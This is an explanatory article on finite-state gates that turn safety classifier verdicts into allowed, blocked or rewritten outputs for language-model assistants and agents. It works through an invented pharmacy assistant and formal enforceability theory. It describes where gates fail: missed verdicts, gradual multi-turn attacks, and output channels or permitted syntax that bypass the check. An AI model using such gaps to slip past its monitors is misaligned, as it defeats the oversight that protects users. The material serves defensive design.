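# Finite-State Gates That Turn Safety Classifier Verdicts into Allowed, Blocked or Revised AI Outputs

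## What a gate between a classifier and a model does

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to text. Companies that offer one to the public often also run a safety classifier, a second model that reads the user's message, the drafted reply or both and estimates how likely the text is to break a policy. A gate is the separate software that acts on this estimate by sending the reply, withholding it, changing it or handing the request to a different model. Many gates also keep a small record of what has already happened, and a device that does this is usually described as a finite-state machine.

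### A pharmacy assistant

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain runs a chat assistant that can look up orders and prescriptions. The chain's one firm rule is that the assistant must not reveal another customer's health data. Anna Lind asks whether her prescription is ready. The search returns two records under her surname, and the model drafts: "Your blood pressure tablets are ready. Daniel Lind's insulin arrives on Thursday." The second sentence would reveal to Anna that Daniel probably has diabetes.

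The gate can allow the draft and send it unchanged, block it and send a fixed refusal, or revise it by deleting the second sentence and sending the first, which is all Anna wanted to know. Commercial products offer similar choices. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the documentation of a filtering service from Amazon's cloud business, lists three outcomes for a model's response: the service replaces it with a preset message, masks the sensitive parts with tags such as `{NAME}`, or returns it unmodified. A revised reply may still not comply. A tag would hide Daniel's name, but if he and Anna share a house, she could still guess whose insulin it is.

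The gate compares the score the classifier gives each draft, say from 0 to 1, with a threshold the operator sets, say 0.5. Anna's draft scores 0.91, above the threshold, so its verdict is "violating". A draft about opening hours might score 0.02 and be judged "safe". Some designs add a middle verdict, "uncertain". In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a small open guard model, the score is the probability that the response is unsafe, and the model recalculates it at every position in the reply from the prompt and the text so far. A gate that uses such a classifier can stop a reply mid-sentence.

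*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines these parts exactly for agents, meaning language models that act through software tools. Ray calls the classifier with its threshold a judge, which outputs 1 when the score *s* is at least the threshold θ and 0 otherwise. A gate is a function of the scores, the proposed action and, unlike a threshold alone, the history of actions that have already taken effect. It outputs a decision to allow the proposed action, block it or substitute another.

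### Why a threshold is not enough

The simplest gate has no memory, so the same verdict always has the same result. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) gives a formula for one and calls it a hard gate. The user receives the model's own reply if the label is safe and a fixed response if it is harmful.

Suppose the pharmacy wants to revise flagged replies. The rewriting step removes Daniel's first name and leaves "the other Lind order, insulin, arrives on Thursday". The classifier flags the new version too. A gate without memory sends it for another rewrite, and could keep doing so as long as the rewrites fail. To stop, the gate needs a record that it has already sent this reply for rewriting.

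A gate also needs to keep track of earlier turns in the conversation. If a user asks for Daniel's prescriptions, is refused, and then rephrases the request nine times, a gate without memory treats the ten requests as if they came from unrelated users. The need for memory is even clearer with tool calls. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, starts from the premise that permission may depend on earlier actions, prior authorization, or whether the agent has already attempted the operation. For example, a second refund request on the same order is well formed, so the gate can only recognize it as a repeat if it has a record of the first.

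A finite-state machine is a compact way to write such memory down. It consists of a fixed list of states, a list of events, and a rule, called a transition, that gives the next state for each state and event. For the pharmacy, three states and two events are enough:

| Current state | Event: verdict "safe" | Event: verdict "violating" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: no flag so far in this conversation | Send the draft; stay in Clear | Rewrite the draft; go to Rewritten |
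| Rewritten: a changed draft awaits its verdict | Send the changed draft; go to Watched | Block; go to Watched |
| Watched: the conversation contains an earlier flag | Send the draft; stay in Watched | Block; stay in Watched |

Anna's conversation begins in the Clear state. The classifier labels the model's draft reply "violating", so the gate has it rewritten and moves to Rewritten. If the rewritten draft passes the classifier, Anna receives it and the conversation moves to Watched. From then on, the gate blocks any flagged draft. The same verdict therefore leads to a rewrite in Clear but to a block in Rewritten and Watched, which no single threshold can reproduce. The gate also can't rewrite a draft endlessly, because no transition leads from Rewritten to another rewrite.

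A machine of this kind has a transition function δ and an output function λ. If *q* is the current state and *v* is the verdict, the next state is δ(*q*, *v*) and the decision is λ(*q*, *v*). *CLARITY* (2025), a clinical assistant that routes patients, is one of the few systems with a complete published machine in this form, including a maximum number of attempts for its internal loop. Its events are the user's messages together with the chat history, so the number of possible events is practically unlimited. The pharmacy gate has only two events because the classifier has already reduced every possible draft to one of two labels. That reduction makes the table short enough to check by hand, but it also introduces errors when the classifier assigns the wrong label.

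A three-state gate can miss violations that build up over a conversation. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes conversations in which every turn scores below the threshold but the session as a whole breaks the policy. One type, aggregation leakage, applies to the pharmacy, where a user might ask whether Daniel has an order waiting, then whether it needs a refrigerator, then how often he collects it. If no answer raises a flag, the gate stays in Clear. The paper's remedy is a running score for the whole session, with its own threshold.

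Another remedy is to let the classifier read the whole conversation, though how well that works depends heavily on the classifier. Mishra and colleagues tested both remedies on 972 conversations written by people, 750 of them gradual attacks. Their session scorer ranked an attack above a harmless conversation about 92% of the time. They also gave the full transcript to two existing guard models. Qwen3Guard ranked the attack higher over 99% of the time, and Llama Guard 3 only about 70%. Even an accurate classifier is limited by the transcript, which normally holds only what the user saw. Unless the builder adds them, the transcript leaves out the drafts the gate withheld and the number of rewrites, so the gate has to keep those records.

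### Two ways for the classifier to be wrong

A classifier can pass a reply that breaks the rule, and it can flag a reply that does not. Suppose the pharmacy's staff go through 10,000 drafted replies by hand and compare their own judgment with the classifier's:

| | Reply breaks the rule | Reply complies |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 90 | 198 |
| Classifier passes it | 10 | 9,702 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

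The miss rate, *m*, is the share of violating replies that the classifier passes. In the table it is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-block rate, *f*, is the share of compliant replies that the classifier flags, which is 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. The two rates have different denominators. Because compliant replies far outnumber violating ones, a 2% false-block rate still means that 198 of the 288 flags, more than two-thirds, are mistaken.

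Real violations can be much rarer than one in a hundred. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, sampled the prompts that users sent to OpenAI's models and found self-harm content in 0.04% of them. If the pharmacy's violations were that rare, 10,000 replies would contain four violations, and the same classifier would still raise about 200 false flags.

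The term "false-block" also assumes that a flag ends in a block, but the pharmacy gate first tries a rewrite. Ray counts the judge's false alarms separately from the compliant actions that the gate alters. A customer notices a false alarm only if the gate alters the action.

### Names in use

Few sources use the term "finite-state gate". AWS sells "guardrails", and Ray uses that word alongside "monitor", "interceptor" and "shield". *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) calls the layer a "control plane". In that design, the model proposes an action, and separate software checks the proposal against policy and the true state of the system before the action takes place. Other sources call the layer a "safeguard" or an "enforcement layer".

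Some of these terms mislead, so which component can withhold something matters more than what a paper calls it. A monitor, for example, may only watch. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) separates runtime verification, which observes a running system and analyzes the record, from runtime enforcement, which also controls whether an operation goes ahead. Only runtime enforcement is a gate in the sense used here. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) uses "gate" for each of its four classifiers, and a separate rule blocks the turn as soon as any one of them returns its danger verdict.

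Most companies do not publish their gates as state machines, so an outsider has to reconstruct the states from the documentation. For example, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents that after a flagged request moves to another model, the service keeps a record of the move for about an hour. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* documents that in the chat app, the conversation stays with the second model until the user switches back. Each of these is a state, though neither page includes a diagram, and Anthropic does not publish the routing for each model.

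### From reference monitors to guard models

The idea of a separate checkpoint predates language models by half a century. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of a panel working for the US Air Force, proposed a reference monitor for computers shared by people with different security clearances. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism had to be tamper-proof, the system always had to invoke it, and it had to be small enough to analyze and test completely. The panel found that an existing operating system, GCOS III, did not meet these requirements. Most of GCOS III ran with the memory checks suspended, so the system did not always invoke them. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism did not help, because that added 200,000 to 300,000 instructions,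 far too many to analyze.

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes monitors of this kind as automata that stop a program before it breaks a rule, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file. *More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, extends the model to monitors that insert or suppress actions. The related field of runtime verification developed around the same time. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that runtime verification methods suit language models because a monitor needs only the model's observable outputs, not access to its internals.

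Learned safety classifiers grew out of the moderation of online comments. Jigsaw's Perspective API scored comments for toxicity, and in 2022 Markov and colleagues presented OpenAI's broader filter for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to label both prompts and responses, with categories that users can change through instructions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate classifiers for a model's input and output, and reports that they raised refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations and required 23.7% more compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compared this arrangement with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the conversation, and with a cascade, in which a first check that uses little compute passes only suspicious cases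 to a second that uses more.

### Three questions to keep apart

Anderson's monitor looked up permissions in a list. Today's gates act on a learned estimate, which can be wrong in a way the 1972 requirements did not cover. Information about Daniel's insulin could reach Anna in three ways. The classifier might score the draft 0.91, but a programming error in the table's Watched row sends it anyway. The classifier might instead score the draft 0.2, so that even a correct table lets it through. Or the same model might also write the pharmacy's text messages, which nobody connected to the gate.

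The first kind of failure is a logic error, where the gate doesn't do what its design prescribes for the verdicts it receives. An engineer can check for this in all six cells of the pharmacy table, but the check doesn't show whether the verdicts are correct. *CivicShield* (2026), which describes a design for government chatbots centered on a conversation state machine, acknowledges this limit. Its state logic can be formally specified, but the inputs come from probabilistic classifiers, so the paper claims "structured safety monitoring" and not full formal verification. Ray's proofs about which policies a gate can enforce likewise assume correct answers to every question the policy depends on, and Ray treats the fallible judge in a separate part of the theory.

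The classifier's accuracy is statistical, measured by *m* and *f* on a particular stream of traffic, and it can change while the gate stays the same. AWS, for example, automatically updates the models behind its guardrails and advises customers to keep testing.

Coverage is the share of outputs that pass through the gate, and Anderson's "always invoked" requirement means full coverage. If one leaking reply in ten goes out by text message and bypasses the gate, a tenth of the leaks get through even when the classifier and the table are perfect. Coverage is also the easiest of the three to take for granted. The proof by He and Yu that their control plane keeps every action within policy assumes, among other things, that every change to the system goes through the control plane.

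## Writing a policy that a gate can enforce

"The assistant must not reveal another customer's health data" is a rule written for people to follow. To build a gate from it, an engineer has to restate it as a condition on a log of events: the messages the customer sent, the records the assistant opened, and the sentences it released. Some reasonable rules can't be restated in a form that a gate could enforce, however accurate its classifier, and discovering this while writing the policy wastes less work than discovering it after building the gate.

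### Bad prefixes and safety properties

Schneider's monitor can only halt a program that is about to break the policy. It observes only one run of the program, so the policy has to judge each run by itself. It can't predict later steps, so it can't allow a violation on the chance that they will repair it. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

Rules that fit these limits are safety properties, for which the usual gloss is "nothing bad ever happens". The exact definition treats a policy *P* as the set of endless runs that comply. *P* is a safety property if every run *x* outside it has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue:

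*x* ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *n* such that, for every *y*, *x*₁…*x*ₙ*y* ∉ *P*

That beginning is a bad prefix. In Anna's conversation, the record becomes a bad prefix when the assistant sends the sentence about Daniel's insulin, because nothing it sends later can take that sentence back.

By contrast, a rule might require that every customer who asks about a prescription eventually gets an answer. If Anna has waited an hour, or even a week, the answer may still come. No finite record proves a violation, so a monitor never reaches a step at which it could intervene. Such a rule is a liveness property, meaning that any finite record can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. Schneider gives the example of a seller who must deliver what a customer has paid for. Once the payment arrives, a monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except deliver, but the seller can simply do nothing,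 and halting the seller would not get the goods delivered.

The requirement to judge each run by itself limits how well a gate can enforce the pharmacy's own rule. The assistant might reply "I can't discuss that" when Daniel has an order waiting and "I can't find an order" when he has none. Neither reply contains health data, yet anyone who knows the pattern can tell which case applies. Whether a reply leaks depends on what the assistant would have written in another run, with different records. Computer scientists call this information flow, and Schneider shows that no monitor that judges each run by itself can enforce such a policy exactly. The monitor can enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the policy is met, such as requiring one fixed reply to every question about anyone other than the verified customer. A stricter rule also forbids some harmless replies, and in the extreme case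 it forbids every output.

Schneider writes safety properties as automata in which a missing transition means "halt". The ban on sending messages after reading a file needs only two states. The starting state permits everything, and reading a file leads to a second state that has no transition for sending. Several such automata can run side by side and enforce all their rules at once, so the pharmacy can write one small automaton for each rule instead of a single large one that is hard to read.

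### What a monitor gains by editing

Halting is a blunt response for a chat assistant. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as a machine that transforms a stream of actions, and compares four versions with different powers.

| Automaton | Powers | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Pass an action on, or stop the stream for good | The gate reads the reply sentence by sentence, sends "Your blood pressure tablets are ready" and cuts the stream before the sentence about Daniel. Anna never gets the opening hours that would have followed. |
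| Suppression | Pass, stop, or drop a single action | The gate drops the sentence about Daniel and sends the opening hours. |
| Insertion | Pass, stop, or add actions | Any reply that gives a dose must carry a notice to ask the pharmacist before changing it. The gate adds the notice. If the model writes one too, Anna reads it twice, which does no harm. |
| Edit | Drop and add actions, and so hold them back and release them later | Any reply that gives a dose must also give the tablet strength. The gate holds "Take two each morning" until the model has written "These are the 5 mg tablets", then sends both. |

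An insertion automaton could not enforce the tablet-strength rule, because the gate lacks the information needed to add the strength. A gate that stops a streamed reply mid-sentence, as HaloGuard 2.0's running score allows, is a truncation automaton. A gate that holds the text until the classifier has processed enough of it, then releases it, is an edit automaton. This makes customers wait longer for the first word.

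How much the extra powers achieve depends on what counts as enforcement. Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that everything it lets out obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. In the strictest reading of transparency, the monitor must release each action of a compliant run before it looks at the next one. All four automata then enforce exactly the safety properties, as long as the program is free to attempt any sequence of actions. The extra powers don't help because once a monitor has altered a bad beginning, it can no longer release unchanged a good run that starts the same way.

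A looser reading of enforcement accepts any output equivalent to the original run. An edit automaton can then enforce every computable property of finite runs by holding back all text until the text so far complies, then releasing it. Enforcing the tablet-strength rule requires this ability to hold text back. "Take two each morning" breaks the rule on its own but complies once the strength follows, so the rule is not a safety property of the stream.

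Policies are harder to enforce on runs that never end. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, found that, apart from a corner case, an edit automaton that must reproduce compliant runs exactly can enforce renewal properties. Under a renewal property, an endless run complies exactly when it passes through infinitely many points at which the record so far complies. At each of those points, the monitor can release what it is holding. A chat made up of separately checked replies has such points, but a run governed by a rule that every opened complaint must eventually be closed may not. If a new complaint always arrives before staff close the last one, at least one complaint is always open, so the monitor would hold everything back forever even though every complaint eventually gets closed.

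Holding back an action also requires that the program can carry on as if the action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor can't pretend to send a message, wait for the recipient's answer, and later decide not to send it. A gate can usually hold back chat text, since the model doesn't need a reaction to one sentence in order to write the next, but it can't hold back a tool call whose result the model needs to continue.

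### Events a gate can see but not stop

A monitor can't even enforce every safety property. "No customer waits longer than a minute" has bad prefixes, namely every record in which a customer is still waiting when the minute runs out. But as Schneider pointed out, a monitor can't stop time, so it can't prevent these violations.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues turned this observation into a theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, which divides events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure, because it can count clock ticks and refuse logins until enough have passed. It can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of every request. After three ticks without a delivery, the record still complies, but the next tick breaks the rule, and the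 monitor can't prevent a tick. In general, a rule is enforceable only if the monitor can always prevent the event that would complete a violation.

The pharmacy gate can refuse replies and tool calls. It can observe but not prevent what customers type, the passing of time, and changes that staff make to a customer's permissions. So the gate can't enforce "no conversation may contain another customer's health data", because Anna can type Daniel's diagnosis herself. "The assistant must not send another customer's health data" avoids this problem because the gate can refuse the assistant's replies. Readers of a policy document could easily mistake the two rules for each other.

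An engineer can check a policy for this fault before building anything. In a deterministic automaton, where each event leads to only one next state, the engineer looks for a compliant state from which an unstoppable event leads straight to a violation. For finite automata in general, Basin and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete. A program can always solve it using memory that grows moderately with the size of the automaton, but it may need a very long time for large ones. If the policy needs a stack of unlimited depth, for example to undo an arbitrarily long series of steps in reverse order, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case.

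### Actions that cannot be taken back

Ray applies this theory to agents that send email and move money. The gate has to decide on each proposed action before it takes effect, because nobody can take it back afterwards. A gate is sound if, whatever the agent proposes, the sequence of actions that take effect never contains a bad prefix. It is transparent if, whenever the agent's whole stream of proposals complies, the actions that take effect match the proposals at every step. A gate needs both properties, since one that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent.

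Ray's Theorem 1 assumes that every question the policy uses is answered correctly and that at least one run complies. Under these assumptions, a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent if and only if the policy is a safety property and a machine of the gate's own kind can recognize which finite records are still good. That machine has a finite list of control states (like the pharmacy's table), a limited number of registers that store data such as a customer number, and counters, which it may keep separately for each recipient.

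One half of the proof constructs the gate, which runs the recognizer alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the recognizer into a bad state. The other half shows that a gate can enforce only safety properties. If a policy is not a safety property, some endless run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run could still be extended into a compliant one. Suppose an agent proposes this run one action at a time. At each step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, could be the start of a compliant run, so transparency requires the gate to allow the proposed action. The whole violating run therefore takes effect, and the gate is not sound. Ray shows that letting the gate decide at random does not solve this problem.

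The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property, but an edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment until the confirmation comes. If payments take effect immediately and can't be undone, the gate has to decide when the agent proposes one. Allowing the payment is not sound, because the confirmation may never come. Blocking it is not transparent, because the agent might have been about to pay and confirm, as the rule requires. The policy can instead say "no payment before a confirmation", which is a safety property that a gate with two states can enforce. If the pharmacy's assistant charges cards for refills, its policy should therefore require the customer's confirmation before each charge.

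The pharmacy gate can also rewrite replies. Substitution doesn't make any further policies enforceable, as Ray shows, but it can reduce the harm from false alarms. If blocking a compliant reply counts as a loss of 1 and rewriting it as a loss of at most ℓ, substitution cuts the expected loss per compliant reply from the false-block rate *f* to at most ℓ*f*, provided that every such reply has a rewrite that also complies. With the pharmacy's false-block rate of 2% and a rewrite that annoys customers a quarter as much as a refusal, the expected loss falls from 0.02 to 0.005.

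### Rules about data and rules about meaning

Theorem 1 assumes correct answers, and whether an engineer can supply them depends on the question. Ray follows an email and payments assistant under three policies:

- **P1:** never email a text containing personal information to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- **P2:** never let the transfers to any one recipient exceed a cap within a day.
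- **P3:** after the user revokes access, send nothing more.

For P2, the gate needs a running total for each recipient and a trusted clock to determine the day. For P3, it needs to remember one fact. Ordinary code can check both policies exactly, so a gate built by the recipe in Theorem 1 enforces them. P1 relies partly on data, the approved list, but whether a text "contains personal information" is a judgment about its meaning that only a fallible classifier can make. For P1, Ray replaces the guarantee on every stream with a statistical bound on misses, which depends on how the operator calibrates the threshold.

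The pharmacy's rule about health data is the same kind of rule as P1. No exact test can determine whether a sentence reveals something about another customer's health. But the pharmacy can add a rule that the assistant may open only the verified customer's records, which the gate can check exactly by comparing two customer numbers. Under this rule, the search for "Lind" never returns Daniel's record, so the model has no insulin order to mention. The rule is stricter in Schneider's sense and has the usual drawback, since it also locks out a daughter who collects her father's tablets, unless the pharmacy keeps a list of such permissions. The pharmacy also still needs the classifier, because Anna may mention Daniel's illness and the model may then draw conclusions from it.

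Experiments with language-model agents show how much this distinction matters. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) gave agents multi-step office projects in which some steps had to wait for others, some were cancelled, and none could be repeated without permission. A separate module tracked the state of each step. A model with 235 billion parameters completed 38% of the projects without error when given only the conversation. An accurate checklist in every turn raised this to 55%, direct instructions based on the state to 84%, and a gate that refused forbidden steps to 98%. The gate was nearly always right because whether a step is done or cancelled is a recorded fact.

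The result reversed on PM-Bench, a test in which the agent must recognize from free text when to act. There the gate enforced a model's judgment of the text, and a smaller, 35-billion-parameter agent did worse with the gate than with the conversation alone. Zhang and colleagues also note that a gate of this type can refuse an action but cannot force one. In the office projects, it could stop an agent from repeating a finished step but, because of the limit on liveness rules, could do nothing about a step the agent left out.

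### Whether a rule can ever fire

As a policy grows, its author needs to know whether each part still has an effect. A mistyped condition may produce a rule that no sequence of actions can break. The gate would then run for months without blocking anything, and its log would look as if every action had complied with the policy. Ray asks whether a program could detect this in advance by deciding, for any set of rules, whether some sequence of actions leads to the bad state.

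Whether an author can check in advance that a policy never reaches its bad state depends on how its rules count. If the policy has two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero, the problem is undecidable. Marvin Minsky showed that two such counters, together with a finite list of states, can imitate any computer program. An author could therefore write rules that reach the bad state exactly when a given program stops. No method can tell for every program whether it will stop, so no method can check every such policy in advance. The gate would still work, because it only has to carry out one transition for each proposed action, which remains easy.

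Checking a policy remains decidable when it includes caps and revocations. In the decidable class that Ray describes, counters only go up, and each rule compares a counter with a fixed number, never with another counter. Suppose the pharmacy allows three refill orders per customer per day. A checking program needs only the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and "more than 3", because the exact number makes no difference beyond the cap. It also needs to follow only one customer, because any sequence of actions that breaks the cap breaks it for some particular customer. The problem is then in PSPACE, like the enforceability check for finite automata.

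A policy writer can easily break these restrictions by accident. For example, a rule that refills may not outnumber returns compares two counters, and Ray warns that such comparisons can make counters that only rise as powerful as counters that can also fall. A fixed upper limit on every counter avoids this problem because the gate then has finitely many states, provided it stores no other unbounded data.

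### What the gate does with a violation

Soundness and transparency still leave a gap in the specification. Bielova and Massacci (2008), in *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?*, found it by accident when they tried, as an exercise, to prove that an edit automaton from the literature enforced the policy its designers had described. The policy was that anyone who takes apples in a market must pay for the same number. The paper that presented this example included a hand-drawn automaton for the policy and, separately, a theorem with a method for constructing an automaton for any policy. The hand-drawn automaton behaved differently from the one constructed by that method.

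In one of their test sequences, a customer takes one apple without paying, browses, pays for two apples and takes two. The English description seems to require a warning about the unpaid apple, followed by the browsing and the correct purchase of two. The hand-drawn automaton issues the warning and completes the purchase but omits the browsing. The automaton built by the theorem's method outputs nothing. It releases only the longest beginning of the input that complies, and no later action can make the sequence comply once the customer has taken the unpaid apple, so it withholds everything that follows too.

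The formal definition allows a gate to output nothing once a run breaks the policy. Transparency applies only to runs that comply from the start. For all other runs, soundness requires an output that obeys the policy, and an empty output does. If the pharmacy built its gate this way, one sentence about Daniel in a draft would silence the assistant for the rest of the conversation, and Anna's later question about opening hours would get no reply. A machine-checked proof of soundness and transparency would not reveal this fault. Ray's recipe avoids it by leaving blocked actions out of the history that the recognizer reads. For the same reason, a gate built strictly by that recipe can't count refused attempts, which the pharmacy's Watched state has to do.

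A policy therefore needs a separate part that prescribes the output for runs that violate it. Bielova and Massacci wrote the apple policy as a table of sample inputs and expected outputs, which exposed cases that were unclear in the English text, such as whether a customer may start a second purchase before finishing the first. The pharmacy can make the same kind of table. If one sentence of three concerns Daniel, the gate should send the other two in their original order. If the whole draft concerns Daniel, it should send a fixed refusal. If Daniel has given written permission for Anna to collect his insulin, somebody at the pharmacy has to decide what the rule means, because its original wording, "another customer's health data", is unclear in this case.

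### A rule in AgentSpec

Policy languages for agents turn these choices into short programs. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present one in which each rule names an event, a list of conditions and a response. Their opening example concerns an assistant that can transfer money. The user often sends money to a son called Bob, but one day the assistant might pick a different Bob:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
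trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Just before any transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member. The exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient is someone else, the agent pauses and asks the user to confirm. A rule can list several conditions, and it applies only when all of them hold. The other possible responses are to stop, carry out a predefined action, or have a language model examine the situation and choose the next step.

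In the same notation, the pharmacy's two rules about other customers would look like this:

```
rule @open_own_records_only
trigger OpenRecord
check
    !belongs_to_verified_customer
enforce
    stop
end

rule @no_health_data_of_others
trigger SendReply
check
    reveals_other_customers_health
enforce
    stop
end
```

The two rules have the same form but differ greatly in reliability. `belongs_to_verified_customer` compares two numbers, while `reveals_other_customers_health` uses a classifier with a miss rate and a false-block rate. A reviewer can't tell this from the rules and has to look up how each condition works. The right response also depends on who the user is. `user_inspection` suits the bank customer, who owns the money. In the pharmacy, the user is Anna, and asking her to approve a reply about Daniel's insulin would show her the health information the rule is meant to protect.

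Memory is also hidden from a program that checks whether rules can ever fire. The published grammar has no states or counters, so a cap on refills or the pharmacy's Watched state has to go into the code behind a condition, and the program would process only the condition's name.

Wang and colleagues report that their rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and added only milliseconds of delay. They also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for household robots. About 96% of the cases those rules flagged were real hazards, but the rules caught only about 71% of all hazards. Reviewers have to look for missing rules as well as wrong ones, and missing rules are harder to spot.

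Finally, the trigger has to cover every action the policy is meant to control. Schneider warned that a ban on sending messages works only if the formal event "send" covers every way the program can send one, including any "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. `SendReply` covers the chat window but not the pharmacy's text messages, so those need their own trigger.

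## Placing the gate and choosing what the classifier reads

Anna asks whether her prescription is ready, which gives a classifier nothing to flag. The leak starts when the search returns Daniel's record and the model writes about it. A gate that checks only what customers type would miss the leak, however accurate its classifier. The position of the gate determines which text the classifier can read, how long customers wait and how much computing each reply takes.

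| Position | What the check can use | Main cost | Policies that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the prompt | The customer's message and earlier turns | A short wait before the model starts | Bans on kinds of request, such as asking for a lethal dose |
| On the finished reply | The complete draft | Writing the whole draft before anyone sees it | Bans on content that is recognizable by itself, such as a card number |
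| On the exchange | The draft and the conversation that led to it | More text for the classifier to process | Rules that depend on who is asking or what the words stand for |
| Inside generation, with a token mask | The text so far and a grammar | Writing and maintaining the grammar | Rules about form, such as which commands and values the model may write |

### Prompts, replies and exchanges

*SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defenses, groups the defenses by whether they act before, during or after the model's work. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) explains that a check on the prompt works even with a rented model whose internals the builder can't inspect, and that it rejects a bad request before anyone pays for a reply. A check on the reply can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt, but only after the model has written the whole answer.

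*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) measured the difference with 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. The complete system, which checks both prompt and reply, let one attack succeed and took an average of 0.3 seconds per request, because most requests never reached the model. Without the prompt check, 27 attacks succeeded and the average time rose to 4 seconds. Removing only the reply check made almost no difference. HarmBench consists mainly of openly harmful requests, which a prompt check handles best, but the prompt check would contribute nothing on conversations like Anna's.

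A classifier that reads only the reply can also lack the context it needs to judge it. "The insulin arrives on Thursday" complies if Anna asked about her own insulin but breaks the rule if the insulin is Daniel's. The pharmacy therefore needs an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the conversation. Even the conversation may not be enough, because the customer number and the records behind the reply are in the pharmacy's database.

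Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how much such background can matter. Their system answers questions from retrieved passages, then checks whether the passages support the answer. On 200 examples, withholding the passages from this final check cut its accuracy from 96.0% to 69.5% and raised the share of answers it blocked from 5.5% to 34.0%. The same model answered from the same passages in both conditions, so the extra blocks came from withholding the passages from the check. The pharmacy should likewise give its classifier the verified customer's number and the records the assistant opened.

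### Masking tokens inside generation

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A token mask acts between these two steps, so the model never generates the forbidden text.

Sharma (2026), in *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)*, proposes this method as the main gate for agents in hospitals and other regulated settings. Software compiles the policy's grammar into a finite automaton whose transitions are the permitted tokens. Before each token, it finds the automaton's current state *q* from the text so far, lists the tokens that have a transition from *q*, and changes the logit *L* of every token *k*:

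*L*′(*k*) = *L*(*k*) if *q* has a transition for *k*, and −∞ otherwise

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit, and *e* to the power of −∞ is zero. The model therefore can't produce a forbidden token, however high its original logit was.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant opens records by writing a command such as `open_record(4471)`, where 4471 is Anna's customer number. During Anna's session, the grammar allows only the tokens of 4471 after the opening bracket. This exactly enforces the rule about opening records, without rejecting or retrying drafts. But if the model was about to open Daniel's record to answer a question about him, the grammar makes it open Anna's instead, and the reply might present her data as his. The grammar therefore needs to include a way to decline, such as a `cannot_open` command.

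A mask restricts an output's form but not its meaning, as Sharma acknowledges. A harmful action written in permitted syntax goes through and gets a clean entry in the audit log. In the pharmacy's replies, a grammar could forbid the name "Daniel" but not every way of referring to him, such as "the other Lind order".

Grammars can also become too large. When several rules apply at once, the combined automaton may need a state for every combination of their states. Three rules with 20 states each need at most 8,000 states, but five such rules may need 3.2 million. Sharma estimates that the vocabulary of clinical actions typically needs between 100 and 10,000 states. Changing the policy in the middle of a command is also difficult, because the new automaton may have no state that matches the half-written text. Sharma's design finishes the command under the old policy and switches to the new policy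 before the next command. The design aims to enforce policies in less than a millisecond, but this has not yet been tested on production hardware.

### What reaches the customer before the check

Most chat products stream replies, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. Checking a streamed reply means choosing between delaying the text and risking that users see unsafe text before it is checked. For example, a model that writes 50 tokens per second takes 8 seconds to write a 400-token reply, and a check might take 0.1 seconds.

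| Design | First words appear after | Reply is complete after | Unchecked tokens the customer may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole reply, then show it | 8.1 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 0 |
| Check every 50 tokens, hold text back until it passes | 1.1 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 0 |
| Check every 50 tokens, show text at once | 0.02 seconds | 8.0 seconds | 50, or 55 if the stream continues during the check |

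Suppose the model writes *r* tokens per second and the classifier checks each chunk of *n* tokens in *c* seconds. If text is held back until it is checked, the first words appear *n*/*r* + *c* seconds after the model starts writing. If text is shown immediately, up to *n* + *rc* tokens are exposed before the check finishes. Holding text back delays the start by about a second but the end by only 0.1 seconds, because the model writes the next chunk while the classifier checks the last one. The delay at the end stays this short as long as checking a chunk takes less time than writing one.

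Short replies are the least protected when the gate shows text immediately. Anna's draft is about 20 tokens long, so she would read all of it, including the sentence about Daniel, before the first check began.

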